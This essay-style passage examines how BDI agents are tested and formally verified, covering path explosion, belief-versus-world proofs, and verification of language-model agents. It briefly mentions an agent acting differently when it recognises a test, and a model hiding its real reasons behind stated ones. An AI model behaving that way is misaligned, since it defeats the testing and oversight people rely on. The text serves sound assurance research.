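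Suppose a version of the lifter has the goal of clearing a slab and two plans for doing so:

- **Jack plan:** place a jack, raise the slab, put a prop under it.
- **Cable plan:** attach a cable, drag the slab away.

If the lifter gave up as soon as a plan failed, it would have seven possible paths. Two would end in success, one for each plan, and five would end in failure, one for each action that might fail.

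Most BDI interpreters try another plan instead, which is called failure handling. The lifter then has 19 paths:

| What happens | Successful paths | Failed paths |
|---|---|---|
| The jack plan succeeds at once | 1 | 0 |
| The jack plan fails at one of three actions, then the lifter tries the cable plan | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| The cable plan succeeds at once | 1 | 0 |
| The cable plan fails at one of two actions, then the lifter tries the jack plan | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
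| Total | 7 | 12 |

A tester could easily cover 19 paths, but the number multiplies when the agent pursues one goal after another. If the lifter has two slabs to clear, any of the seven successful paths for the first can be followed by any of the seven for the second, which gives 49. For ten slabs, there are 7¹⁰ = 282,475,249 successful paths, compared with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 without failure handling.

In the programs that Winikoff and Cranefield analysed, plans also contain subgoals that have plans of their own. The smallest program in their main comparison has three levels of goals. Every goal has two plans, and every plan above the lowest level has two subgoals. The tree contains 62 actions, but the agent performs only 13 of them if nothing goes wrong.

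They also analysed a real application, a prototype for managing business processes at the car maker Daimler. They had a published diagram of its 57 goals but not the program, so they had to assume how many actions each plan contained.

| Program | Failure handling | Successful paths | Failed paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 actions | No | 128 | 614 |
| 62 actions | Yes | 6.33 × 10¹² | 1.82 × 10¹³ |
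| Daimler workflow, one action per plan | No | 294,912 | 812,651 |
| Daimler workflow, one action per plan | Yes | 9.66 × 10¹¹ | 6.27 × 10¹¹ |
| Daimler workflow, four actions per plan | No | 294,912 | 3,250,604 |
| Daimler workflow, four actions per plan | Yes | 2.98 × 10²⁰ | 9.69 × 10²⁰ |

Testing every successful path of the 62-action program would take 73 days at a million tests per second. For the Daimler workflow, with four actions per plan, it would take over nine million years. A conventional program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about seven billion paths, and most such programs have far fewer.

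The researchers checked their counting method by running two small programs on JACK, an industrial BDI platform, and forcing every possible choice of plan and every possible failure. The runs produced 6 and 162 paths, as the researchers had predicted.

The Daimler developers specified ten test scenarios. They reported that they could find and correct errors quickly by running the model, but that defining plan conditions that gave the right behaviour in all ten was one of their big challenges. Testing was useful, but ten scenarios are a tiny sample of even the 294,912 paths on which nothing fails.

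### Covering every branch instead

Testers rarely try to cover every path, even in conventional software. The usual minimum is branch coverage, which requires the tests to take each branch at least once, but not in every combination. By this standard, BDI programs are much easier to test. Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, calculated that 141 tests would cover every branch of the 62-action program. His preliminary analysis, *How Testable are BDI Agents?* (2016), had put the number at 78, but either is feasible. Failure handling, which causes the huge growth in paths, has little effect on the number of tests needed for branch coverage.

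A conventional program of the same size needs at most 62 tests if it has no exception handlers (code that deals with errors). With one handler, a realistic number for a program this small, the maximum is 122. A program made up of deeply nested handlers could need 1,892, but Winikoff considers such a program pathological. He compared four program sizes, and the BDI program needed more tests in three of them. In the fourth, a conventional program with a realistic number of handlers could need 6,940 tests, while the BDI program needed 1,585. By this standard, BDI programs therefore seem only somewhat harder to test.

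The lifter shows that branch coverage can miss a danger that depends on the step at which a plan fails. With one slab to clear, nine tests can cover every branch, even if the tester treats a plan tried second as separate from the same plan tried first. Suppose the jack plan fails at its last step, leaving the slab on the jack without a prop. If the lifter then switches to the cable plan and drags the slab, the slab may fall on the person. If the jack plan had failed at its first step, dragging would have been safe, because the slab would not have moved.

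Branch coverage requires at least one run in which the prop fails and at least one in which the lifter drags the slab after the jack plan has failed, but these can be different runs. If the cable happens to come loose in the test where the prop fails, the lifter never drags the raised slab, and all nine tests pass. A tester who covered all 19 paths would find the fault.

Winikoff and Cranefield chose to count whole paths because an agent's earlier actions can change the effect of a later plan. The satellite study gives some support to this choice. Its developers had tested their program in simulation and on a physical rig but missed the case in which the agent learned of a second broken thruster after it had abandoned a manoeuvre.

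Still, covering every path is often unnecessary for this argument. The lifter's fault depends on one failed plan and the plan that follows it. If nothing about one slab affects the next, 19 tests are enough for ten slabs as well, because the other 282 million paths only repeat the same behaviour in new combinations. But if the cable frays a little with each slab, the lifter might fail only on the eighth, and 19 tests on single slabs wouldn't reveal that.

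A good coverage criterion for agents would therefore require tests of every combination of events that can affect one another. Branch coverage is too weak for this, and path coverage is usually too strong. The difficult part is working out which events those are. Testing each subgoal separately doesn't avoid this problem. Winikoff and Cranefield point out that it is hard to ensure the tests cover every situation in which the agent may attempt the subgoal.

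### What the path counts leave out

Counting paths gives each one the same weight, however unlikely it is. Suppose each of the lifter's actions has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others. Although 12 of its 19 paths end in failure, the lifter fails in only about 5% of runs. Without failure handling, it would fail in 27% of runs that started with the jack plan and 19% of runs that started with the cable plan.

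Winikoff and Cranefield found the same effect in larger programs. With four levels of goals, three plans for each goal, three subgoals in each plan and a 5% chance that any action fails, the agent fails 98% of the time without failure handling and 0.86% of the time with it. These figures assume that another plan is always applicable until the agent has tried them all. If there is a 5% chance at each attempt that no plan is applicable, the failure rate with failure handling rises to 16.5%.

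Failure handling therefore makes an agent both more reliable and harder to test. It makes failed runs so rare that a tester may seldom see one. Developers could switch it off or keep their goal-plan trees small, but they would lose much of the flexibility that led them to choose a BDI program. Leaving out the less likely paths still leaves too many to test. A program with 363 actions has about 10¹⁰⁷ successful paths, and 8.7 × 10⁴⁷ remain if the tester counts only those on which at most a tenth of the actions fail.

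However, a tester can estimate how often the lifter violates its specification without covering every path. If the lifter violated it in more than one mission in 1,000, it would have less than a 5% chance of behaving correctly in all 3,000 of a set of randomly chosen missions. This is true however many paths the program has, and it is the strongest reply to the argument from path counts.

The reply relies on demanding assumptions. The test missions have to contain the same mix of situations as real ones, and the simulator has to reproduce details such as the timing differences that broke up the drones' formation. The agent must also behave the same way even if it can recognise a test. The number of tests needed grows as the acceptable risk shrinks, so showing that the lifter drops a slab on someone in fewer than one mission in a million would take about three million missions without an accident.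 That might be possible in a fast simulator, but not on a training ground.

The path counts are too high in some respects. Winikoff and Cranefield assume that the interpreter may try a goal's plans in any order. If the lifter always tried the jack first, it would have 10 paths instead of 19. They also assume that all goals in a tree, or at least all goals at the same level, have the same number of applicable plans. Real programs are less regular, so Winikoff and Cranefield also analysed the Daimler workflow.

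In other respects, the counts are too low. They ignore data values, so the lifter's path counts as the same whether the slab weighs 50 or 500 kilograms, even if the jack can hold only the lighter one. They also cover only one goal at a time, although an agent may have several intentions. If two intentions involve 13 actions each and the interpreter can switch between them after any action, the actions can run in 10,400,600 different orders, even if none fails.

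### An experiment that would help settle the question

A path count doesn't show how many faults a set of tests would miss. To measure that, researchers could take several working BDI programs and plant faults in them or restore faults that the developers had fixed. Separate teams who don't know what the faults are would then have the same amount of time to find them. One team would aim for branch coverage, another would run random missions in a fine-grained simulator, and a third would use a model checker.

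Some of the faults should appear only after a particular plan has failed, like the lifter's mistake with the raised slab, because branch coverage is most likely to miss these. Existing mutation tools may not produce enough of them. Rodriguez and colleagues explain that the tool they used on the drone changes the Java code generated from the agent program. It therefore can't make some changes that would be simple in the agent language, such as changing the order in which the agent considers its plans.

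If the branch-coverage team found nearly all the faults, including those that depend on earlier failures, the huge number of possible paths would matter little in practice. Branch coverage would be too weak a standard for robots that work close to people if the team missed many faults that the model checker found. The random missions would show whether running a large number of tests could make up for those misses.

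The model-checking team might also run out of time, given how slowly AJPF runs. In 2014, Winikoff and Cranefield thought formal methods weren't yet ready for industrial-scale agent systems. They suggested that, until there is a better way to assure such agents, people should treat them somewhat like human pilots, whom nobody can test in every situation, and add safeguards such as a backup system.

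The experiment would also need suitable programs. Winikoff and Cranefield had trouble finding even one industrial application to analyse, because many published accounts of BDI systems give too little detail about goals and plans.

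## Does a proof about beliefs say anything about the world?

A conventional safety proof shows that nothing bad ever happens (`□ ¬bad`). Dennis and colleagues instead check that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening (`□ B_agent ¬bad`). They treat success in the same way, replacing "something good eventually happens" (`◇ good`) with "the agent eventually believes that something good has happened" (`◇ B_agent good`). They accept that these guarantees cover the system's decisions and not its effects on the world. A robot with false beliefs can satisfy the safety formula even when something bad is happening. It can also satisfy the weaker version that AJPF can express, which requires only that the agent never believes something bad is happening (`□ ¬B_agent bad`).

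A requirement about an agent's beliefs doesn't imply the corresponding requirement about the world, or vice versa. If the waste-store rover mistakes a shadow for an imminent collision, it may violate `□ B_agent ¬bad` although nothing bad has happened. If it mistakes an obstacle for a shadow, it may satisfy the formula and still crash. A verifier who has proved one requirement therefore needs further premises to prove the other.

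### The reasons for checking beliefs

To get a result about the world, a verifier has to model the world as well as the program. One standard way is to use a hybrid automaton, a set of discrete states, each with equations for how continuous quantities change. For the lifter, one state might be "driving", in which its position changes with its speed, and another might be "lifting". A checker works out which values these quantities can reach in each state before the machine moves to the next.

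Dennis and colleagues explain why this works poorly for agents that make complicated decisions. The values the machine can reach in a state depend on the values it had on entering that state, so a verifier generally can't check a few states without exploring the whole automaton. Many checkers accept only restricted kinds of equation, and they slow down badly as the decisions become more complex. Modellers therefore often replace the agent's reasoning with an arbitrary choice among all the outcomes that reasoning could produce. The checker may then report a crash that couldn't happen, because the real agent would have rejected the choice that led to it. Even a successful proof may depend on assumptions about the world hidden in the model's code.

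The remaining argument is about responsibility. Engineers may already trust the control system and mainly want to know whether the agent decides as a competent human operator would. After an accident, investigators want to know what information the machine had and what it was trying to achieve. If a pilot flies into a hill because of a faulty altimeter reading, investigators look for the cause in the altimeter.

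These are good reasons to check decisions separately, but it isn't safe to check only the decisions, because a faulty sensor can harm the person under the rubble as much as a bad decision can.

### A robot that cleans its own records

Winikoff (2010), in *Assurance of Agent Systems*, gives an example of an agent that succeeds only according to its own beliefs. A robot has to clear rubbish from a grid. For each square, it stores the amount of rubbish it believes is there, or marks the square "unknown". It senses unknown squares, picks up rubbish and carries it to a bin. It has achieved its goal when it is holding nothing and its records show no rubbish in any square.

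Winikoff first gives an informal proof that the robot always succeeds. The proof uses a number M that measures the remaining work:

`M = h/2 + Σ w(square)`

Here h is the amount the robot is holding, and w is the recorded amount in each square. For an unknown square, w is one more than the largest amount that any square can contain. Each action except moving reduces M:

- Sensing an unknown square replaces its w with a smaller number.
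- Picking up t units reduces w by t and increases h/2 by t/2, so M falls by t/2.
- Dropping the rubbish in a bin reduces h to zero.

Moving leaves M unchanged, but the robot never moves twice in a row. M therefore keeps falling until it reaches zero, which is when the robot has achieved its goal.

M contains no term for the rubbish that is actually in a square. Suppose the robot starts with a false record that a dirty square is clean. It never visits the square, M reaches zero and the robot stops, believing it has cleaned everything. The proof's conclusion about the records is correct, but the square still contains rubbish.

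The opposite mistake makes the proof itself fail. If the records show two units of rubbish in a square that is actually empty, the robot picks up nothing, so t is zero, M doesn't fall, and the robot keeps trying forever. The proof assumes that picking up rubbish always changes the records, which is true only if the records match the world. Winikoff observed both faults when he ran the program. AJPF tries every possible percept, so it should expose the endless loop, but it can't reveal that a square the robot believes to be clean is dirty.

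Requiring that every square actually be clean may demand too much, because a blocked path can make success impossible. Winikoff therefore considers requiring success only if some sequence of actions would achieve it. But suppose a prize is behind one of two doors and the agent may open only one. Opening the right door would win the prize, but the agent has no way to know which door that is. A fair requirement about results in the world therefore has to take account of the agent's information.

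### From beliefs back to the person under the rubble

For the searching robot, Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions about the world to what AJPF has established about the program:

- **Sensors:** at every moment, the searcher believes that it sees a person if and only if the two are in the same square.
- **Movement:** at every moment, the searcher believes that it is in a square if and only if it is there.
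- **The person:** there is one square in which the person stays throughout.

They conclude that the searcher will eventually find the person, meaning that the two are in the same square and the searcher believes it sees someone. The argument runs as follows:

1. AJPF has shown that if the searcher never believes it sees a person, it will at some time believe that it is in each of the nine squares.
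2. Suppose it never believes that it sees a person. Then at some moment it believes that it is in the person's square.
3. Its movement is correct, so it really is there.
4. The person hasn't moved, so the two are in the same square.
5. The sensors are correct, so the searcher believes that it sees a person. This contradicts step 2.
6. The searcher must therefore believe at some moment that it sees a person. The sensors are correct, so the person is there.

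An automatic theorem prover confirmed the result for the three-by-three grid.

Step 4 of the proof fails if the person can move. Suppose the person is at `(2,2)` when the searcher checks `(0,0)` and records it as empty. Before the searcher reaches `(2,2)`, the person crawls to `(0,0)`. The searcher visits all nine squares, concludes that the area is empty and leaves. Every sensor reading was correct, and so was the record for `(0,0)` when the searcher made it. Inspecting the robot could not have revealed the problem, because the false assumption was about the person.

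A jammed motor would break step 3 instead. A sensor that misses people would break step 5, and one that raises false alarms would break step 6. The proof is useful even when an assumption is doubtful, because it shows which step depends on it.

The movement assumption can fail even if the motors work perfectly. The searcher's program records the new position before it sends the command to move, so its belief about its position is false while the robot is driving. Unless the formula ignores those moments, the assumption is false in every run in which the robot moves. A theorem of the form "if these assumptions hold, the robot finds the person" would then be true, but we could not use it to conclude anything about this robot.

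A weaker assumption solves the problem:

`□ (B_searcher at(X,Y) → ◇ at(robot,X,Y))`

For step 3, it is enough that whenever the searcher believes it is in a square, it is there then or later. This holds for a robot that arrives a few seconds after updating its records, but not for one whose motors jam on the way.

No sensor is correct all the time, so Dennis and colleagues want to extend their method to probabilities. A simple version already follows from the proof, because the conclusion is at least as likely as the assumptions. Suppose the other assumptions hold and the robot takes nine readings, each with an independent 98% chance of being correct. All nine are correct in 0.98⁹, or about 83%, of missions, so the robot finds the person in at least that share of them. If the sensor instead gives wrong readings throughout 2% of missions and is perfect in the rest, the robot finds the person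 in at least 98%. The sensor's average accuracy is 98% in both cases, so average accuracy alone isn't enough to calculate how often the robot will succeed.

### The satellites: what the team verified and what it only tested

The agent controlling each satellite couldn't reason directly about a fuel pressure of 65.3. A separate layer, which Dennis and colleagues call the abstraction engine, turned such measurements into beliefs such as "this thruster is broken". It also passed the agent's instructions to the control software. The reasoning engine chose what to do, the continuous engine calculated routes, and the physical engine operated the thrusters.

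The team model-checked only the reasoning engine. They read the abstraction engine's code to find out which beliefs it could produce, but didn't verify that it produced them at the right times.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Measurements become beliefs | Tests of the whole system |
| The agent chooses actions based on its beliefs | Model checking |
| The continuous engine supplies a route on request | Tests, and an assumption in the theorem |
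| Following the route eventually makes the agent believe that it has arrived | Tests, and an assumption in the theorem |
| A satellite that believes it is in position really is | Tests, and a further assumption needed for any claim about the world |

In the check that covered only 33 states, AJPF took the third and fourth rows as assumptions and showed that the satellite would eventually believe it was maintaining its position. Much of this result comes from the assumptions, because one of them already states that the agent will believe it has arrived. Beyond that, the check shows that the agent asks for a route, follows it and then switches to holding its position. The team suggest that separate results about the control software and sensors could extend this to a proof that the satellite really reaches its position, but they don't provide those results.

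They also verified that a follower tells the leader it is maintaining its position only if it believes that it is. This check covered 472 states and took just over three minutes. Another, which covered 1,563 states and took almost 11 minutes, showed that the leader never believes it has assigned two satellites to the same place. If a follower is wrong about its position, however, it sends a report that matches its belief but is false. The leader may then believe that the formation is complete while one satellite is out of position.

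The theorems include explicit assumptions about routes and thrusters, which was one of the method's main aims. But another assumption is built into the artificial environment that supplies the percepts. To limit the search, Dennis and colleagues assumed that reasoning takes no time, so percepts could change only when the agent acted. The checker therefore didn't explore cases where a thruster breaks between two steps of reasoning. They say this in their paper, but it isn't visible in the formulas alone.

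### A car that believes it is at a safe distance

The third example comes closest to combining a proof about an agent with one about physical motion. Loos and colleagues had used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems with continuous motion, to show that a car with adaptive cruise control would not hit the car in front. Their controller may brake with at least a certain force, choose any acceleration within its limits if the distance is safe, or stand still if it has already stopped.

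Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent to make these decisions and used AJPF to show that it accelerates only if it believes the distance is safe. They assume the system calculates the safe distance correctly. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The following car takes one second to react, during which it may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. It covers 31 metres in that second and another 102.4 metres while braking. The car in front stops after 90 metres, so the gap must be more than 43.4 metres. A programmer who forgot the reaction time would conclude that any gap was safe, because both cars need 90 metres to brake. The AJPF result would still hold, since the agent would accelerate only when it believed the distance was safe.

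The AJPF proof also establishes less than the KeYmaera proof requires. In the KeYmaera proof, a moving car has to brake when the distance is unsafe. AJPF's formula rules out only acceleration, so an agent that kept a constant speed while much too close would satisfy it. The agent's program does contain a plan to brake when the agent stops believing that the distance is safe, but the formula doesn't require the agent to carry out that plan.

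A complete argument would therefore need a stronger result about braking, evidence that beliefs about distance are accurate and arrive within the reaction time, and evidence that the brakes deliver the force assumed in the proof.

### An unmanned aircraft and the Rules of the Air

A regulator has to certify a civil aircraft before it can fly. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues investigated whether model checking could provide some of the evidence for certification. They modelled a basic control system in Promela and used Spin to check it against selected Rules of the Air from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority. In a related report, *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, they added probabilities to the model.

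Webster and colleagues also checked a BDI agent with AJPF. *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft* gives 23 properties based on the rules and on notions of good airmanship. This proof of concept combines formal verification with flight simulation, which can expose problems that arise outside the agent's reasoning.

One rule forbids an aircraft to taxi on certain parts of an aerodrome without permission. A version about beliefs might be:

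`□ (A_aircraft taxi → B_aircraft has_permission)`

If the aircraft's radio software wrongly records permission for another aircraft as permission for this one, the agent satisfies this formula when it taxis, but the aircraft breaks the rule. A human pilot could make the same mistake, and *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) compares the AJPF check to checking that a human pilot obeys the rules.

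*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes verifying an agent against a subset of the Rules of the Air as necessary but not sufficient. It points out that knowledge of the rules is only one of many tests that pilots have to pass. For example, a person who knew every rule would still not get a licence if they couldn't understand the radio.

Turning the rules into formulas is another source of error. According to *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023), the regulations contain about 15,000 words, and some passages can be interpreted in several ways. Formalising all the rules would be impractical, so a regulator has to check which ones the verifier left out and whether each formula matches its rule.

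*A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle* (2016) instead starts with a model of how an unmanned aircraft moves and aims to derive from it a faithful, finite model with probabilities that a checker can explore. This addresses a weakness of choosing percepts at random, which covers every listed possibility but doesn't show how likely each one is.

### Different methods for different parts

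Winikoff argues that formal verification is too narrow on its own. He cites Donald MacKenzie's analysis of about 1,100 computer-related accidental deaths up to 1992. Poor interaction between people and computers caused over 90% of them, physical faults such as electromagnetic interference caused about 4%, and software faults caused no more than 3%. A proof that the code met its specification would have addressed only the last group. These figures are old and mostly concern systems that people operated, so they don't show what share of failures in autonomous robots would come from false beliefs. But they support his point that a safety argument has to include more than the program.

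He recommends stating requirements in terms of the world. For a radiotherapy machine, this means the dose the patient receives, not the dose the software calculates. Engineers then have to show how the calculated dose leads to the received dose, with stronger evidence where the risk is greater. The evidence can include proofs, tests, estimates of failure rates and monitors that check assumptions during operation.

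Winikoff describes how Rushby and colleagues used model checking to look for situations in which a model of a cockpit system diverged from a model of what pilots believed about it. A verifier could compare a robot's beliefs with a model of its surroundings in much the same way.

Most research has had a narrower focus. A systematic review of 231 studies of agent verification, published between 1995 and January 2017, counted 96 that used model checking or related formal methods, 36 that used testing or debugging during development, and 20 that used runtime verification. Temporal properties were the most common subject, with 47 studies, while 23 dealt with knowledge and only 10 with BDI properties. About half of the work applied to the design stage and a quarter to running systems. The counts don't measure which methods found the most faults. Still, the small share of work on running systems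 is a concern, because a sensor can fail or a buried person can move while the system is running.

The survey of autonomous robots by Luckcuck and colleagues covers a wider range of machines. It concludes that testing and simulation alone don't provide enough evidence for certification, and lists many alternatives. For example, researchers used the probabilistic checker PRISM on a swarm of foraging robots and generated runtime monitors for an autonomous rover. These choices make sense because a swarm's success may depend on chance, and a rover can encounter conditions its designers didn't expect.

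The same reasoning applies to the parts of a single machine. The 2020 certification framework separates a layer for reactions and control from a layer for rules, and uses different kinds of evidence for each. Dennis and colleagues likewise propose program model checking for the agent, and probability or continuous mathematics for the rest. For the search robot, this could mean AJPF for the agent, measured error rates for the person sensor and physical tests for the motors. None of these covers the assumption that the person stays still. The rescue service would have to drop that assumption, perhaps by having the robot search the squares again.

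Luckcuck and colleagues' design for the waste-store rover uses neural networks only for narrow tasks such as classifying images, so a verifier can check the BDI agent's decisions separately. If a network classifies a shadow as an obstacle and the rover avoids it, an operator could see the mistake in the image that the Explainer stored.

An inspector could also ask why the rover can't go to a waypoint that is too close to a storage drum. The agent would evaluate the instruction without carrying it out, and the Explainer would give the reason. This would test whether the agent applies its safety rule to its map. If someone had moved the drum without updating the map, the rover might still approve a dangerous route. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet implemented the proposed design, so it provides no evidence of how often operators would notice such mistakes.

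### Whether the separate results fit together

Two correct results can lead to a false conclusion if they use the same word differently. For example, "safe" has to mean the same distance in the agent's program as in the proof about motion. Each assumption also needs support from elsewhere, and that support can't be circular. Suppose one check shows that the searcher will eventually send a message if the lifter eventually signals that it is ready, and another shows that the lifter will eventually signal if the searcher eventually sends a message. Both results would hold even if the two robots waited for each other forever.

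For the search robots, a theorem prover has confirmed that the conclusion follows from the listed assumptions, but this doesn't show that the assumptions are true of a physical robot. The satellite and car studies also leave the argument from sensors to physical results incomplete.

Winikoff's practical way to look for missing assumptions is to make a series of comparisons between testing and proof, changing only one thing at a time. He first compared random tests of his cleaning robot with a systematic run through almost 36 million starting configurations on a two-by-two grid. A hundred random tests found two of the four kinds of error that occurred when the grid had at least one bin, and a thousand found all four.

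He then wrote a second version that closely followed the definitions in his proof, and tested it on about 13 million configurations of a two-by-four grid. The errors were largely the same, although the second version rejected negative amounts of rubbish, which the first had accepted. When he required a bin to be present and the robot to start with no records about rubbish, he found no errors in 3.3 million configurations, which suggests that these were the assumptions missing from his proof.

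But these comparisons can't reveal an assumption that every version shares. In all of Winikoff's versions, paths are never blocked and nobody drops more rubbish while the robot is working. A physical trial could expose such assumptions. Researchers could have the search robot look for a movable dummy in a building where cameras record the true positions of both. For each mission, they would compare the robot's beliefs with the recording, note which assumptions held and check whether the robot found the dummy.

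If the robot failed only when at least one listed assumption was false, this would be good evidence that the combined argument was sound. A failure in which every assumption held would show that the argument was incomplete or partly wrong. The trial would also show how often the assumptions hold. If the dummy's movements or the sensor's errors made them false in half the missions, the theorem could be correct and still be of little use to a rescue service.

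## Do the methods carry over to agents whose beliefs are learned?

Suppose a developer removes the searcher's plans and lets a language model choose its moves. Before each move, the model receives a text containing its instructions, the sensor readings so far and notes from earlier steps, and it outputs the next square to visit. A verifier who wants to know whether `B_searcher area_empty` is true now has no belief base to query, although it is natural to say that the robot believes four squares are empty and intends to check a fifth.

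A verifier could instead look for signs of the language-model searcher's belief in several places. The robot's notes may contain the sentence "all squares are empty", the model may answer yes when asked whether the area is empty, a pattern in its internal calculations may appear whenever the area is empty, or the robot may leave. The BDI searcher's interpreter chooses plans by consulting the same belief base that the verifier reads, but the language-model searcher's signs can conflict, and nobody has shown which of them, if any, is the belief.

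*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces the difficulty to how models encode information. Belief, intent, truthfulness and instruction-following share internal features, so a small change in the context can change what the model writes without any change of belief that a verifier could track. *Are language models rational?* (2024) adds that people may learn a fact from a model because the model stores the information, even if the states that store it aren't states of knowledge. People can also learn facts from an encyclopaedia, which has no beliefs.

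Describing a model as having beliefs can still help to predict its behaviour, as the intentional stance suggests. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examined whether one underlying belief could account for a model's different outputs in single-shot decision problems. Highly capable models were coherent enough for such descriptions to predict their behaviour well, but early models were not necessarily. This evidence helps in deciding how to describe a model, but it isn't enough to prove something about every run, because a description can predict most choices and still miss the one in which the robot abandons someone.

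### Memory, objectives and tool calls

Developers commonly map the BDI terms onto parts of the software around the model. The first two columns below show the mapping given in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025). A tool call is a structured request from the model for other software to do something, such as search a database or start a motor.

| BDI term | Counterpart in a language-model agent | How the match can fail |
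|---|---|---|
| Belief | Working notes, records of past cases, stored documents | The model ignores or contradicts a stored sentence |
| Goal | Requests from users, alerts, and constraints such as budgets and safety limits | The model pursues something other than what the text asks for |
| Intention | Active plans, queued tool calls, workflows | The model departs from the plan it wrote |

The mapping identifies text that a verifier can read, but no rule forces a language model to act on a sentence in its notes. A BDI interpreter, by contrast, won't start a plan whose condition fails.

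Intentions raise the same problem. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes a way to check them on four benchmarks, including web navigation and software repair. The agent declares a plan before it acts. A rule-based program then matches the declared steps to the executed actions and requires every step it can score to appear in the right order. This gives "keeps its intention" an exact meaning, although not quite Rao and Georgeff's. If a searcher declares a tour of nine squares and finds the person in the second, it should drop the other seven, but the check would count that as a departure from the plan.

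A model's stated reasoning may not reveal its real reasons. Herrmann and Levinstein warn in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that a model recommending job candidates could misuse race while giving entirely different reasons.

### Keeping the commitments in a written program

One approach is to use a learned model only for suggestions and leave the decisions to an ordinary BDI program. That program stores its beliefs, goals and intentions as explicit data, so the tools for checking them still work.

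*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys 98 papers that combine machine learning with BDI agents or similar designs. Fifty of them use language models. Eighty-one deal with belief representation, planning or both, but only seven deal with belief revision, and most of those seven convert sensor output into beliefs without resolving conflicts between those beliefs. None deals with option generation, the step in which an agent works out which goals it could adopt.

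Agiollo and Omicini suggest that researchers have avoided these steps because they require formal checking, which opaque models make very difficult. This gap is partly good news for verifiers, because if nobody has a reliable learned method for deciding what the agent should commit to, there is a good case for leaving that decision in written code.

People use the phrase "BDI agent with a language model" for different divisions of labour, however. In one design in the survey, by Montagna and colleagues, a learned component recommends an action by adding a belief to a Jason agent, and the agent then decides whether to follow the recommendation or its programmed expert knowledge. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes another, in which developers write the plan library in restricted English but the language model updates the beliefs and selects the intentions. This second design resembles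 a BDI agent, but checking the plan library wouldn't establish which plan the agent will choose, because the language model makes that choice.

Nowaczyk works through an example in which the model only proposes. A company operates autonomous electric vehicles, and one of them reports that its battery is too hot:

1. A goal manager turns the alert into a diagnosis task.
2. A planner, which is often a generative model, suggests that fast charging and hot weather have unbalanced the battery cells. It proposes fetching more detailed temperature data and running a simulation.
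3. A separate component checks the suggestion against known types of failure, and the proposed tool calls against company policy.
4. An execution gateway checks the details of each call and runs the simulation in isolation.
5. If the simulated risk is above a set limit, a supervisor program authorises a reversible reduction in power and alerts the operator. If any check fails, the system takes no physical action and passes the case to a person.

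This is an illustration, not an experiment, but it shows that the commitment lies in the supervisor's rules. Whatever the model outputs about the battery, the power will change only if those rules allow it.

The same arrangement would suit the lifter. Recall the dangerous case in which its jack plan fails and leaves the slab raised, and it then drags the slab with a cable. Suppose a language model may propose only three things: use the jack, drag the slab, or call the operator. A written plan accepts "drag" only if the lifter believes that the slab is on the ground. AJPF can treat each proposal as a percept that may take any of the three values, and check this property:

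`□ (A_lifter drag → B_lifter slab_down)`

If AJPF finds no violation, the result holds for any language model that makes the proposals, even one that always proposes dragging. The developer can therefore retrain or replace the model without repeating the check, which is the best argument for a written shell.

The shell is less helpful with "eventually" properties. AJPF would also explore the run in which the model keeps proposing to drag a raised slab and the shell keeps rejecting the proposal, so the person is never freed. If the developer added a plan that calls the operator after three rejections, AJPF could verify that repeated rejections always lead to a call for help, but not that the lifter completes the rescue.

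The result also depends on where `slab_down` comes from. If the model writes that belief itself from a camera image, an error in interpreting the image can still lead the lifter to drag a raised slab. A pressure sensor would be a better source.

The shell also makes the agent less flexible. A language model is attractive partly because it may propose something that no programmer listed, but a shell that permits only three proposals discards all others. Nowaczyk's design reduces this loss by giving each tool its own narrow permissions. The model could freely request readings and simulations, which move nothing, while proposals that move rubble must come from the verified list.

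### Keeping the belief outside the model

Developers can also write the belief store without writing the rest of the agent. In *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a belief store outside the language model maintains a probability for each of a finite number of possible states, and the model uses these probabilities to choose an action.

Suppose the searcher's grid contains exactly one person, who is equally likely to be in any of the nine squares. The sensor misses a person 10% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the robot checks one square and detects nobody, the probability that the person is there falls from 1/9 to 1/81, and the probability for each other square rises to 10/81. The probability for the checked square never reaches zero, but a specification could require the robot to keep searching until it is below a stated limit. A probability is more informative than the BDI searcher's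 entry, which records the square as empty.

*Belief Engine* (2026) does something similar for simulated debates. One setting controls how strongly new evidence moves an agent's opinion, and another how strongly the agent holds to its initial position. Changing these settings had predictable effects on the agents' positions across different language models.

An external store makes the belief readable, but the model may still act against it. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) describes software that logs both the belief and the action, so a researcher can compare what the agent did with the action the belief supported. The software also checks each action before carrying it out and substitutes a safe one if necessary. From such a log, a researcher can tell that the searcher left although its belief store put the chance of a missed person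 at 40%, but not what the model relied on instead.

### Reading beliefs from the model's internals

Researchers can also look for the belief inside the model. As a language model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. A probe is a small separate program that predicts something from the activations alone, such as whether the sentence the model has just processed is true. Researchers train it on examples whose answers they know. A linear probe adds up the activations using fixed weights, which define a direction along which true and false sentences separate.

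A successful probe may have found a belief, or it may have found something that merely accompanies one. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, each of which a representation can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the readings are mostly true on questions where the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** the readings fit together logically and don't change when someone rephrases a sentence.
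- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model uses the representation, in a role suitable for a belief, to determine its output.

They include more than accuracy because one type of probe had earlier been over 80% accurate on common facts but fell to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences containing "not". More varied sentences would help with that fault, but many properties coincide with truth on any set of well-known facts, such as being easy to confirm online or being what most Westerners believe.

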